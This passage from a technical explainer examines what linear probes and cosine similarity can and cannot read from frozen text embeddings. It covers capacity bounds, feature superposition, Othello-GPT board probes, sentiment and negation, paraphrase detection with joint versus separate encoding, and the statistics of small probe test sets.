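The count also applies to features that encoders don't store along a line. Lee and colleagues list several, including the months of the year, which researchers found arranged in a circle in GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B. For 12 points in a plane, the formula gives 134 labellings out of 4,096. On a circle, these are the labellings where the positive months form an unbroken run, plus the two where all or none of the months are positive. A linear probe restricted to that plane could detect "is a summer month" but not "has 31 days", although a month's position on the circle determines both.

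In high dimensions, by contrast, a flat boundary can produce too many labellings. It can produce every labelling of $N$ items if $N$ is at most $d + 1$. At $N = 2(d+1)$ it can produce exactly half, and Cover therefore described the capacity of such a classifier as two random patterns per adjustable weight. For a linear probe on a 768-number embedding, the halfway point is 1,538 items. The share of labellings the probe can fit drops sharply around that point, from more than 99.9% at 1,400 items to less than 0.01% at 1,700.

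Perfect accuracy on 1,000 training sentences is therefore no evidence that an embedding of this size represents the property.

A perfect fit also doesn't settle how the probe will classify a new sentence. Cover called a new point ambiguous if some boundaries that fit the training data put it on one side and some put it on the other. Suppose all the labellings that a linear probe can fit are equally likely. With 768 dimensions and up to 768 training items, every new point is ambiguous. With 1,538 items, about 96% still are, and with 4,000, the number in Moghadasi's sentiment experiment, about 24% are. Cover pointed out that this calculation ignores how real categories cluster and how training methods tend to place the boundary midway between the classes. Both help real probes generalise, but whether they help enough has to be tested on new items.

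A probe trained on only "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad" will usually fit polarity perfectly, despite the proof, because in a real encoder the four embeddings hardly ever lie exactly in one plane. A linear probe can produce all 16 labellings of four points that don't share a plane. With large enough weights, it can use even a tiny, accidental deviation from the plane. The fit is meaningful only if the probe also works on adjectives that were not in the training set.

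### Interference between features

So far the embedding has held two features in two dimensions. Language models seem to track far more features than they have dimensions, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, survey the theory of how they might do it. In the usual model, feature $j$ has a vector $u_j$, and the embedding is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by the feature's value $z_j$ for the text in question:

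$$h = \sum_{j} z_j\, u_j .$$

Most values are zero for any one text, since a sentence expresses only a few of all possible concepts. A linear probe for feature $i$ takes the inner product of $h$ with a probe vector $p_i$:

$$p_i \cdot h = z_i\,(p_i \cdot u_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(p_i \cdot u_j).$$

The first term is the signal, and the second is interference, the part of the reading that comes from other features. Each inner product $p_i \cdot u_j$ measures how strongly the probe for feature $i$ responds to feature $j$.

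Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) illustrate this in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* with the features "cat" and "happy", whose vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ are far from perpendicular. The probe vector $(1, -0.75)$ still reads "cat" perfectly, because its inner product is 1 with the first vector and 0 with the second. The feature vectors may overlap as long as the probe for one feature is perpendicular to the vectors of the others. But if a third feature, "rain", has the vector $(0, 1)$, no probe vector in two dimensions can be perpendicular to both "happy" and "rain" and still respond to "cat". For a text about a cat in the rain, the probe above gives 0.25 instead of 1.

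A nonlinear probe can sometimes remove the interference between features. Shi and colleagues describe two features that share a single dimension. If one feature raises the number stored there, the other lowers it, and the two are rarely active together, then applying ReLU to the number and to its negative recovers both features' values almost perfectly. The best linear probe explains only half of the variance of each. For the yes-or-no question of whether a feature is active, though, a linear probe with a threshold would do nearly as well, since the sign of the number shows which feature is active.

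Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions it takes to store $m$ features (here $m$ is no longer a margin) if at most $k$ are active at once. With nonlinear methods, about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering signals that are mostly zeros from few measurements. The method searches through all the feature values that would produce the observed vector and picks the set with the smallest total size. With linear probes the requirement is nearly quadratic in $k$. About $k^2 \log m$ dimensions suffice, and at least on the order of

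$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}$$

are necessary.

The quadratic growth comes from bounding the worst-case error. If every inner product between a probe and another feature is below $\varepsilon/k$, then $k$ active features change the probe's output by less than $\varepsilon$ in total. Random directions in $d$ dimensions have inner products of around $1/\sqrt{d}$, so getting them below $\varepsilon/k$ takes on the order of $k^2/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions. Ensuring this for all pairs of features multiplies the dimension by a factor logarithmic in the number of features.

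Garg and colleagues show that no other arrangement does much better. They consider the $m \times m$ table of all inner products between probes and features, whose diagonal entries are close to 1 but whose rank is at most $d$. They prove that if $d$ is too small, some probe must respond noticeably to at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of those responses have the same sign, so a text in which exactly those $k$ features are active makes the probe's reading wrong by more than $\varepsilon$. The same lower bound on $d$ holds for yes-or-no features and probes with a threshold, and applying a ReLU to the probe's output doesn't lower it.

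In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) apply these formulas to a million features with 100 active at once, and get about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery. Language models' hidden states commonly have 4,096 dimensions, which is between the two. The calculation sets the formulas' unknown constants to one, so the results are order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

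### Worst cases and typical inputs

The quadratic bound applies if the probes must work for every possible set of $k$ active features. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, September 2026) drops this requirement. For a given set of active features and randomly chosen feature vectors, about $k \log m$ dimensions suffice for linear probes with high probability, because interference terms with random signs mostly cancel. The sum of $k$ such terms, each around $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, is typically about $\sqrt{k/d}$, so $d$ only has to grow in proportion to $k$. In the worst case, the terms all have the same sign and add up to $k/\sqrt{d}$.

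Without noise, Vompa's condition is

$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. Take a million features, ten of them active, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure. The condition then asks for about 1,530 dimensions. The construction that Garg and colleagues use to cover every set asks for about 25,800. The two results don't conflict, because a few combinations can fail badly while nearly all of them work.

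A probing experiment measures average accuracy on more or less ordinary inputs, so Vompa's setting is the closer match. But it still requires all million features to be readable at once, which is more than most experiments need. For one feature, the factor $m$ drops out of the logarithm, and about 420 dimensions are enough. So if feature vectors were random, crowding would seldom explain why a probe for a single property fails outright on a modern embedding.

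Trained networks often give related features, such as "Christmas" and "December", overlapping directions rather than random ones. This overlap helps with the usual combinations and hurts with unusual ones, like Christmas in July. Vompa calls the connection to the workings of language models speculative.

Experiments on artificial data confirm that linear probes are weak on unusual combinations of features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated sparse features, compressed them into fewer dimensions and trained a linear probe to tell whether one feature's value was above 0.5. Some pairs of features never occurred together in training. On these held-out combinations, with up to 500 features, the linear probe was right 83% of the time. A method that first learned the feature vectors and then searched for a short list of active features reached 92%, and the same search using the true vectors reached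 about 97%.

On real activations, the search method's advantage over linear probes nearly vanished. Using one layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, linear probes averaged 95.62% across eight text-classification datasets and the search method averaged 95.79%. On one of them, sentiment in Amazon reviews, the scores were 96.80% and 96.97%. But none of these datasets held back particular combinations from training, so they couldn't test for the weakness that linear probes had shown on the artificial data. It is still unknown how much worse linear probes do on, say, adjectives that never appeared with "not" in training.

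### Every subset at once

Embedding search raises a similar question about dimensions. The search engine turns the query into a vector, takes its inner product with every document's embedding and returns the $k$ documents with the highest scores. The query vector corresponds to a probe's weights, and the documents it should return correspond to the positive cases.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions it takes if every possible set of $k$ documents is to be the top result for some query. All vectors have length 1, and the lowest score inside the set must exceed the highest score outside it by at least $2\gamma$. For $N$ documents they prove that

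$$d \ge \frac{\ln\binom{N}{k}}{\ln(1 + 1/\gamma)} .$$

The proof is a packing argument. Two different sets $S$ and $S'$ each contain a document that the other lacks. The query for $S$ must score the document from $S$ higher than the one from $S'$ by $2\gamma$, and the query for $S'$ must do the reverse, so the two query vectors must be at least $2\gamma$ apart. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around all the query vectors therefore don't overlap. These balls all fit inside one ball of radius $1 + \gamma$, so comparing volumes limits the number of query vectors.

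For a million documents and $\gamma = 0.1$, the minimum is 12 dimensions for sets of 2, 52 for sets of 10, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000.

Weller and colleagues then tested the limit in practice using "free" embeddings. They left out the text and encoder and adjusted the query and document vectors directly by gradient descent, which no real encoder could match. They added documents until the optimiser could no longer get every pair right. Getting every pair right with 100 documents took more than 18 dimensions, although the theorem requires only 4. A cubic curve fitted the breaking points closely, and extending it gives limits of about 500,000 documents at 512 dimensions, 4 million at 1,024 and 250 million at 4,096. The experiments used much smaller sizes, so these figures depend on the curve holding far outside the range it was fitted to.

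None of this shows that any particular semantic property is hard to read. A million documents contain about 500 billion pairs, and the limit applies to an embedding that must make every one of them linearly readable. A property such as polarity picks out only one subset, and a single coordinate, +1 for favourable texts and −1 for unfavourable ones, is enough to make it linearly readable however many documents there are. The theorem implies that an embedding with too few dimensions must fail on some subsets, but it doesn't identify them.

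### Othello-GPT

The best-known case of a linear probe missing something a model had stored is the Othello model from the first section. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained this small GPT on 20 million random games to predict a legal next move. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, yet the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

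To find out whether the model kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each tile was empty, black or white. The error of linear probes never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% for the same probes on an untrained network. MLP probes reduced the error to 1.7% on the trained model, but did hardly better than linear probes on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, the representation did not have "a simple linear form".

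The researchers also tested whether the model used the information the MLP probes had decoded. They altered the model's internal vectors until the probe classified one tile as a different colour, and the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the board with that tile changed.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same trained model but changed the labels from black and white to "mine" (the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent).

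| Probe and labels | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|
| Linear, black / white / empty | 75.0% |
| MLP, black / white / empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine / yours / empty | 99.6% |

A disc's colour can be written as +1 for black and −1 for white, its ownership as +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and the turn as +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Colour then equals ownership times turn, just as the sentiment of "not bad" is the product of the signs of its two words. Black and White alternate, so the two turns are about equally common. In this balanced case, neither factor alone helps a linear probe predict colour, and neither does a weighted sum of the two.

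The 75% score also fits this explanation. About 53% of the tiles in Li and colleagues' data were empty, and whether a tile is empty doesn't depend on whose turn it is. A probe that identified every empty tile and guessed the colour of the rest at random would score about 76%.

Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the model used the directions their probes had found. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the internal vectors flipped a tile. The model's predictions contained an average of 0.10 errors relative to the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.72 when the direction was not added. Li and colleagues' more complicated method had left 0.12 errors. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned similar features of the board.

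The negative result from the first linear probes was therefore correct, but it showed only that colour wasn't linearly readable. Finding the right labels took an insight into the game, but a mechanical check can point to the same problem. On Black's turns, "black" and "mine" mean the same thing, so a linear probe trained only on those positions can read colour. Similarly, among phrases that contain "not", polarity is the reverse of valence. If separate linear probes for negated and plain phrases succeed on new adjectives where a joint probe fails, the embedding contains both factors, but their product isn't linearly readable.

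## Which semantic judgements are hard to read from frozen text embeddings?

Linear probes read topic and sentiment well from frozen text embeddings, do only slightly better than guessing on irony, and mostly fail on relations between two texts that the encoder processed separately. Cosine similarity misses much more than probes do because it mainly reflects what a text is about. Sentiment can therefore seem absent from an embedding even when a trained probe would read it easily.

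### When similarity ignores what a probe can read

In Moghadasi's study of eleven frozen encoders, discussed in the first section, linear probes classified the sentiment of film reviews with up to 91.3% accuracy. In the same embeddings, the gap in average cosine similarity between same-sentiment and opposite-sentiment pairs was only 0.003 to 0.064 across two sets of reviews.

A little algebra shows why the gap is so small. Scale every embedding to length 1, and let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the average embeddings of positive and negative sentences. If the two classes are equally common, then apart from sampling error

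$$\text{gap} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert^2 .$$

Because squaring shrinks small distances, Qwen3-Embedding-4B's gap of 0.029 means that the two averages are about 0.24 apart, which is not negligible between vectors of length 1. A probe can put all its weight on the direction between the two averages, but cosine similarity adds up all directions with fixed weights. That direction accounted for between 2.4% (MiniLM) and 6.7% (E5-large) of the variance, so topic, style and wording mostly determine which sentences count as similar.

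The gap is a poor measure on its own because some encoders give nearly all pairs a high similarity, which makes every gap small. Moghadasi found gaps of only 0.020 to 0.080 even for news topics, which these encoders separate well. A retrieval test is more convincing. For each test sentence, Moghadasi ranked all the others by cosine similarity and scored how well the ranking put sentences with the same sentiment first. A random order would score about 50 out of 100. Qwen3-Embedding-4B scored 64.3, and the best encoder, Microsoft's Harrier-0.6B, scored 73.6. Arctic-large scored 54.4, close to random, although a linear probe on its embeddings was right 82.2% of the time. A search for complaints in product reviews with such an encoder will also return many positive reviews of the same product.

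Lin (2026), in *Perceptual Reality Transformer*, gives a short proof that similarity can fail on a property that a linear probe reads perfectly. Suppose an embedding consists of a content vector of length 1 and one extra coordinate, $+\epsilon$ for favourable texts and $-\epsilon$ for unfavourable ones. Take the query "the soup was not bad", a paraphrase such as "I quite liked the soup", and the opposite, "the soup was bad". Let the query and its opposite have the same content vector, because their wording is so close, and let the paraphrase's content vector have similarity $\rho$ to it. Then

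$$\cos(\text{query}, \text{paraphrase}) = \frac{\rho + \epsilon^2}{1 + \epsilon^2}, \qquad \cos(\text{query}, \text{opposite}) = \frac{1 - \epsilon^2}{1 + \epsilon^2}.$$

Suppose a sentence's embedding consists of a unit vector for its content and one coordinate for its polarity, equal to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. The sentence's opposite has the same content vector but the other sign. A paraphrase has the same sign, and its content vector has cosine similarity $\rho$ with the original's. The opposite is then more similar to the original than the paraphrase is whenever $2\epsilon^2 < 1 - \rho$. If $\rho$ is 0.8, this happens unless the polarity coordinate makes up at least 9% of the vector's squared length. A linear probe classifies polarity correctly for any $\epsilon$ above zero, because it needs only the coordinate's sign.

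### How training on related texts shrinks polarity

Most modern text encoders learn from pairs of related texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it, or a title and the article below it. This is contrastive training. For a text $q$ with partner $p$, it minimises

$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{\,s(q,p)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,s(q,p_j)/\tau}},$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity, $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity, and the sum runs over the true partner and many unrelated texts. The loss falls when the partner is more similar to $q$ than the unrelated texts are.

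Moghadasi argues that this training compresses sentiment. "This film is superb" and "this film is dreadful" have the same topic and nearly the same wording, so by the standards of the training data they are almost ideal partners. In Lin's example, the polarity coordinate adds $+\epsilon^2$ to the similarity of two texts that agree in polarity and $-\epsilon^2$ if they disagree. If a text's partner is no more likely to share its polarity than an unrelated text is, these additions are noise. The loss is a convex function of the similarities, so noise raises it on average, and training can lower it by shrinking $\epsilon$. Because the embedding has a fixed length, shrinking $\epsilon$ also leaves more room for topic, which does help to find the partner.

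Texts that are really paired probably share polarity more often than chance, since an angry headline usually accompanies an angry article. Keeping the polarity coordinate should therefore help somewhat in training, and the probe results show that the embeddings retain it.

The evidence that contrastive training is the cause is weak. Moghadasi's main test used Jina-v5-small, an encoder with separate retrieval and classification modes. Switching from retrieval to classification raised the retrieval score for sentiment from 63.2 to 73.8 but barely changed the gap, from 0.039 to 0.043. This suggests that using the wrong mode is only part of the problem, but comparing two modes of one model can't isolate the effect of its training.

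One of Moghadasi's baselines suggests another cause. It averages GloVe vectors, an older kind of fixed word vector, and involves no training on pairs of texts. Its gap was 0.024 and its retrieval score was 54.4, no better than the weakest modern encoders. GloVe learns from which words occur near each other, and "good" and "bad" occur near many of the same words. Contrastive training may therefore preserve or worsen a weakness that embeddings already had.

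### A small head that changes the similarity

If a probe can read sentiment from an embedding, a small network can also rearrange the embedding so that similarity reflects sentiment. Moghadasi trained a network of this kind, called a head, for each encoder and left the encoder frozen. The head has one hidden layer of 256 units and outputs 128 numbers. Its training loss is also contrastive, but it treats any two sentences with the same sentiment label as partners. Training on 4,000 labelled sentences took seconds on an ordinary processor.

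For Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the head raised the retrieval score from 64.3 to 90.3 and the gap from 0.029 to 0.393. Sentiment's share of the variance rose to between 85.5% and 96.7% in the encoders where Moghadasi measured it. New linear probes on the head's output were 1.4 to 5.8 points more accurate than probes on the original embeddings, except with MiniLM, where they were slightly worse, so the hidden layer may have extracted some sentiment information that was not linearly readable before.

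However, the new vectors hold little besides sentiment. On STS-B, a benchmark of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity of meaning, the correlation between cosine similarity and the ratings fell by 38 to 41 points out of 100 in the three encoders tested. For E5-large it fell from 87.7 to 47.0. Joining the head's output to the original embedding reduced the drop to between 2.4 and 12.0 points.

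A search index that has to find negative reviews of a particular product should therefore keep the original vectors too. Moghadasi didn't compare the head with simpler methods, such as stretching the embedding along the probe's direction, so it is unclear whether the hidden layer is needed.

### Properties that probes read poorly

The head helps only with a property that is already readable from the embedding. Moghadasi trained linear probes for nine other labelling tasks. The table gives the results for Harrier-0.6B and compares the probes' accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label.

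| Property | Probe's gain over the most common label (points) | Cosine gap |
|---|---|---|
| News topic | +62.9 | 0.043 |
| Subjective or objective | +42.8 | 0.050 |
| Emotion, six kinds | +35.6 | 0.015 |
| Emotion in tweets | +33.4 | 0.023 |
| Stance on climate | +10.7 | 0.026 |
| Sentiment in tweets | +9.7 | 0.008 |
| Irony | +4.6 | 0.002 |
| Offensiveness | +0.3 | −0.004 |
| Hate speech | −1.6 | 0.003 |

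The gains aren't fully comparable across tasks, because always guessing the most common label leaves more room for improvement in some tasks than in others. With four equally common news topics, this guess is right 25% of the time, so a probe can gain up to 75 percentage points. If 70% of tweets are inoffensive, a probe for offensive tweets can gain at most 30 points. It may rank offensive tweets above inoffensive ones fairly well and still gain nothing if it seldom gives a tweet more than a 50% chance of being offensive.

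Moghadasi calls the results for offensiveness and hate speech "representational absences". A failed linear probe isn't enough to conclude that the embeddings lack information about either, because whether a tweet is offensive can depend on how its words combine, on who wrote it, or on which annotator labelled it.

Sometimes the text doesn't contain enough information to determine the label. Lin used 3,145 written accounts of what people saw while watching a flickering screen, together with their questionnaire answers. Lin measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. Linear probes on three frozen encoders reached an AUROC of 0.89 when predicting whether people had seen complex objects or scenes, but only 0.52 to 0.53 when predicting whether the experience had been unpleasant. A classifier that used word frequencies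 instead of embeddings did no better than 0.54 on unpleasantness, so the most likely explanation is that people described what they saw and left out how it felt.

Linear probes do better on grammatical acceptability, the judgement of whether a sentence is well formed. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes without any human judgements. They took 50,000 sentences from news and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies using a language model's hidden state at the last token. On CoLA, a collection of sentences that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82 across six models. Scoring the sentences by the length-adjusted probability that the same models assigned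 to them gave an AUROC of only about 0.63 to 0.69.

The AUROC varied with the type of error. It was between 0.81 and 0.97 for mismatches such as "these cat", but between 0.63 and 0.70 for errors with quantifiers such as "every" and "no".

The same probes were worse than sentence probability at telling plausible sentences ("the actor won the award") from implausible ones ("the actor won the battle"). This is weak evidence about whether plausibility can be read from the embeddings, because Wang and colleagues trained the probes only to detect damaged sentences. A probe trained on plausibility might do much better.

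Differences in content between sentences can also hide a property. On BLiMP, a test of nearly identical sentence pairs, Wang and colleagues' probe on Gemma-2-9B scored the grammatical sentence higher in 88% of pairs. Within a pair, almost everything else that affects the score cancels out. The probe's AUROC, which also compares sentences from different pairs, was 0.79.

### Seven kinds of qualification

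Lin also tested seven distinctions that change a sentence's meaning but keep its content: certainty, negation, duration, motion, location, control over what appeared, and seeing versus imagining. The sentences came from AI-written templates, such as "I saw x" and "I did not see x", filled with 24 different contents. For each distinction, Lin trained a linear probe on one wording and tested it on new contents in a different wording.

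| Encoder | Average accuracy over the seven distinctions |
|---|---|
| MiniLM | 83.9% |
| MPNet | 93.5% |
| CLIP (text) | 64.0% |

MiniLM and MPNet are sentence encoders, and CLIP was trained to match images with captions. Probes again recovered information that similarity did not reflect. In a test comparing a faithful paraphrase with a minimally changed sentence of opposite meaning, MiniLM's cosine similarity was higher for the opposite sentence in every trial for duration, motion, location and control, but higher for the paraphrase in every trial for negation.

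These experiments are small. Each probe learned from 24 sentences at a time, and each accuracy for a single distinction rests on 48 test decisions. CLIP scored 37.5% on motion (18 of 48), which is within the range guessing could produce. The averages are steadier, but they still depend on seven families of artificial sentences.

Detecting negation is also easier than judging polarity. To separate "I saw x" from "I did not see x", a probe only needs the negation sign $n$. To tell "not bad" from "not good", it would need the product $v \times n$. Lin's templates don't test this, so a probe that succeeds on them can still fail on negated sentiment.

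*Holmes*, a broader survey by Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, found a similar ordering of easy and hard tasks. They trained linear probes on the last layer of 59 language models, using 208 datasets. The probes did better on word forms and sentence structure than on meaning, reasoning or the links between sentences. The size of the difference means little, because the categories contain different tasks with different numbers of labels. Waldis and colleagues suggest that nearby words are often enough to determine a word's grammatical category, whereas meaning and rhetoric depend on a wider context.

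A probe can be accurate overall and still do poorly on some categories. Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, labelled words in *Pride and Prejudice* as referring to a character, time, space, causality or none of these. A linear probe on BERT's vectors was right 94% of the time, but 70% of the words were in the last category. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.97 for characters but only about 0.6 for space and causality. The test set contained just eight causality words, so the causality score could easily have been quite different.

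### Counting propositions

Length seriously confounds some semantic judgements. In *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, Li, Wu and Cui (2026) tested whether an embedding reveals how many propositions, or separate units of meaning, a sentence contains. Three annotators had divided each of 6,093 Wikipedia sentences into propositions. A linear probe learned to predict the number from frozen embeddings of 5,062 sentences and was tested on 539 others.

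Longer sentences tend to contain more propositions. The number of tokens correlated with the number of propositions at 0.749 overall and 0.810 on the test set. The probes' predictions correlated with the human counts at 0.768 to 0.827, and two of the three probes did worse than the 0.810 achieved by counting tokens.

Li and colleagues controlled for sentence length in two ways. First, they ranked the sentences by predicted and human proposition counts, subtracted what length could predict from each ranking, and correlated what was left, which gave correlations of 0.40 to 0.49. Second, they compared pairs of sentences with the same number of tokens but different numbers of propositions. The probes ordered 67% to 71% of these pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

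| Predictor | Correlation with human count | Length-controlled correlation | Equal-length pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM probe | 0.827 | 0.490 | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B probe | 0.768 | 0.399 | 66.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B probe | 0.789 | 0.455 | 71.0% |
| Number of tokens | 0.810 | −0.042 | undefined |

The embeddings contain linearly readable information about the number of propositions beyond what length predicts, but less than the plain correlations suggest. The encoder's size and age hardly mattered. MiniLM, from 2021, did about as well as an encoder from 2025 with nearly 200 times as many parameters.

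Li and colleagues also compared the probes with human agreement. They treat the correlation between annotators' counts, 0.735, as a ceiling and conclude that the probe matches it. But the number of tokens, at 0.810, also exceeds this ceiling, even though it doesn't measure meaning as well as a person does. One reason is that the 0.735 compares pairs of annotators who each make errors, while the predictors are compared with a single checked annotation. A fairer comparison would need the annotators' agreement after controlling for length, which Li and colleagues don't report.

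The probes were least accurate on long sentences. For the longest tenth, which had 48 to 98 tokens, they underestimated the number of propositions by 1.5 to 2.3 on average. An estimate would also be most useful for these sentences.

### Why relations between two texts are harder

Li and colleagues also asked whether a given proposition belongs to a given sentence. For this judgement about two texts, they used a model that reads both together, a version of the encoder DeBERTa trained for natural language inference (deciding whether one text follows from another). It was right on 92.8% of 4,567 pairs. Many of its errors involved definitions from elsewhere in the same article. For example, given a sentence about how "he" began an acting career, it accepted the proposition that a certain named person is an actor.

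Comparing separate embeddings didn't reveal whether a proposition belonged to a sentence. Their average cosine similarity was between 0.68 and 0.71 whether or not it did. Li and colleagues also tried to rebuild the sentence's embedding as a weighted sum of its propositions' embeddings, and report that this left 94% of it unexplained with MiniLM and 99.99% with Qwen3. The two tests must have used differently processed vectors, because if a sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.7 to even one of its propositions, the best weighted sum leaves at most about 71% of its length unexplained. Both tests came from a pilot with 48 sentences, and neither trained a probe on pairs of embeddings. The contrast with 92.8% therefore shows that similarity is a bad test of membership, but not that the embeddings lack the information.

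Paraphrase is a much better test. PAWS is a dataset of sentence pairs that share almost all their words, such as "the dog chased the cat" paired with either "the cat was chased by the dog" or "the cat chased the dog". In *When Does Complexity Conditioning Help a Frozen Sentence Embedding?*, Hwang (2026) measured how well cosine similarity from frozen Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B embeddings followed human labels. The correlation was 0.911 on STS-B but 0.338 on PAWS. PAWS has yes-or-no labels, which limit this kind of correlation to about 0.87, and 0.338 corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.70. Hwang also tried and failed to predict from a single sentence's embedding how hard its pairs would be. That difficulty depends on whether the other sentence differs in some small but important way.

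In *Computation Over Geometry*, Deng (2026) compared separate and joint encoding on the same PAWS sentence pairs, chosen so that paraphrases and non-paraphrases had equal word overlap. For separate encoding, a language model read each sentence alone, and Deng kept the two last-token vectors, $h_1$ and $h_2$. For joint encoding, the model read both sentences as one text, and a linear probe used the last token's vector. The table gives the AUROC.

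| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 0.530 | 0.553 | 0.556 |
| Linear probe on $h_1$ and $h_2$ side by side | 0.473 | 0.508 | 0.483 |
| Linear probe on their products and differences | 0.514 | 0.563 | 0.572 |
| Linear probe on the joint encoding | 0.897 | 0.915 | 0.941 |
| The same, with the second sentence swapped for a random one | 0.542 | 0.499 | 0.520 |

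Encoders built for similarity did little better than the language models did with separate encoding. Most had an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.65, and the best reached 0.70.

Deng treats the side-by-side probe as an upper bound on what two separate vectors offer. In fact it would fail however good the vectors were. Its score has the form $a \cdot h_1 + b \cdot h_2 + c$, so each sentence contributes a fixed amount regardless of the other. Take two sentences $A$ and $B$ with different meanings, and their paraphrases $A'$ and $B'$. For any weights,

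$$\text{score}(A, A') + \text{score}(B, B') = \text{score}(A, B') + \text{score}(B, A').$$

The probe would need both scores on the left to be positive and both on the right to be negative, which is impossible. The same problem arises with "not bad". Even the simpler question of whether two reviews agree in polarity depends on the product of their polarities, which a weighted sum can't compute.

The argument also explains an odd result on another dataset. On pairs of questions from Quora, some of them duplicates, the side-by-side probe reached an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.77, probably because some kinds of question turn up more often in duplicate pairs. When Deng built a set in which every first question appeared once with a duplicate and once with a non-duplicate, the score fell to between 0.55 and 0.60. Deng suggests that the probe detected a shared topic in the first result, but a weighted sum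 can't detect that either.

Cosine similarity multiplies the two vectors' coordinates but gives every product the same weight, so the many words the sentences share outweigh the difference in who chased whom. The probe on products and differences is a fairer test because it learns its weights, but it only pairs each coordinate with the same coordinate in the other vector. If the relevant information lies along a direction that mixes many coordinates, the probe may also need products of different coordinates. Two vectors of 4,096 numbers have nearly 17 million such products, but Deng's probes had about 1,200 training pairs.

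More data and more flexible probes recovered part of the information. An MLP probe on the two vectors was at chance with 1,200 pairs but reached an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75 with 49,000. A small attention network given the frozen vectors of all tokens in both sentences stayed near chance up to 20,000 pairs. With 49,000, it reached about 0.7 for most models and 0.87 for Qwen2.5-14B. Separate encoding therefore preserves some of the difference between "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", but the probe has to learn from scratch how to compare the two sentences.

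When two sentences are encoded jointly, the language model compares them itself. Its attention layers multiply the vectors of tokens in one sentence with those of tokens in the other, so they can match "dog" with "dog" and detect that the dog is the chaser in one sentence and the chased in the other. Later layers can turn the result into a single feature of the last token, which a linear probe can learn to read from 1,200 examples. An encoder that processes one sentence at a time can't do this, because it has no information about which detail the other sentence will change. Fine-tuning can make such an encoder preserve more of the details that a particular dataset tests.

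Joint encoding takes more computation, since the model must process every pair of texts rather than each text once. Comparing a thousand sentences with each other takes a thousand separate encodings but about half a million joint ones. Search engines therefore often use embeddings to find a few candidates and a joint model, called a reranker, to rank them.

Models that read both texts together can also fail. On the PAWS pairs, the reranker BGE-reranker-large reached an AUROC of 0.940, but two rerankers trained on MS MARCO, a collection of web searches, scored only 0.545 and 0.558. These two were trained to judge whether a passage is relevant to a query, and a passage in which a cat chases a dog is still relevant to a search about dogs chasing cats.

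## Could a better-trained or better-placed probe have succeeded?

A better-trained or better-placed probe could often have succeeded. A probe can fail because it had too few examples, noisy labels or poor training settings. It can also fail because it was applied to the wrong layer, or because averaging across tokens obscured the one that was relevant. These problems lie outside the encoder, and fixing them has turned poor scores into nearly perfect ones on the same frozen model. An MLP probe can sometimes recover more, but its success is harder to interpret because the probe may have computed the property itself.

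### Too few test cases

Suppose a polarity probe classifies 60 of 100 test phrases correctly, and half of the phrases are favourable. An accuracy $\hat a$ measured on $n$ cases has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.049 .$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 50% to 70%, so the probe's true accuracy could be close to guessing or nearly 70%. Random guessing would produce 60 or more correct answers in about 3% of such tests. An experimenter who wants an 80% chance of telling a true accuracy of 60% from guessing needs about 194 test cases.

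Trying many layers makes it more likely that one probe will score well by chance. If 30 probes guessed independently, at least one would reach 60% accuracy about 58% of the time. Neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, so the real figure is lower, but still well above the 3% chance for a single probe.

Comparing two probes can take far more data. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) used a statistical test based only on the cases where exactly one of the two probes is right. With 1,024 test sentences, they couldn't reliably tell whether BERT or averaged GloVe vectors were better for reading verb tense, but 4,096 were enough. On another task, detecting whether two words in a sentence had been swapped, even 16,384 test sentences were too few to show a reliable difference between a linear probe and a small MLP probe.

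### Too little training, or the wrong kind

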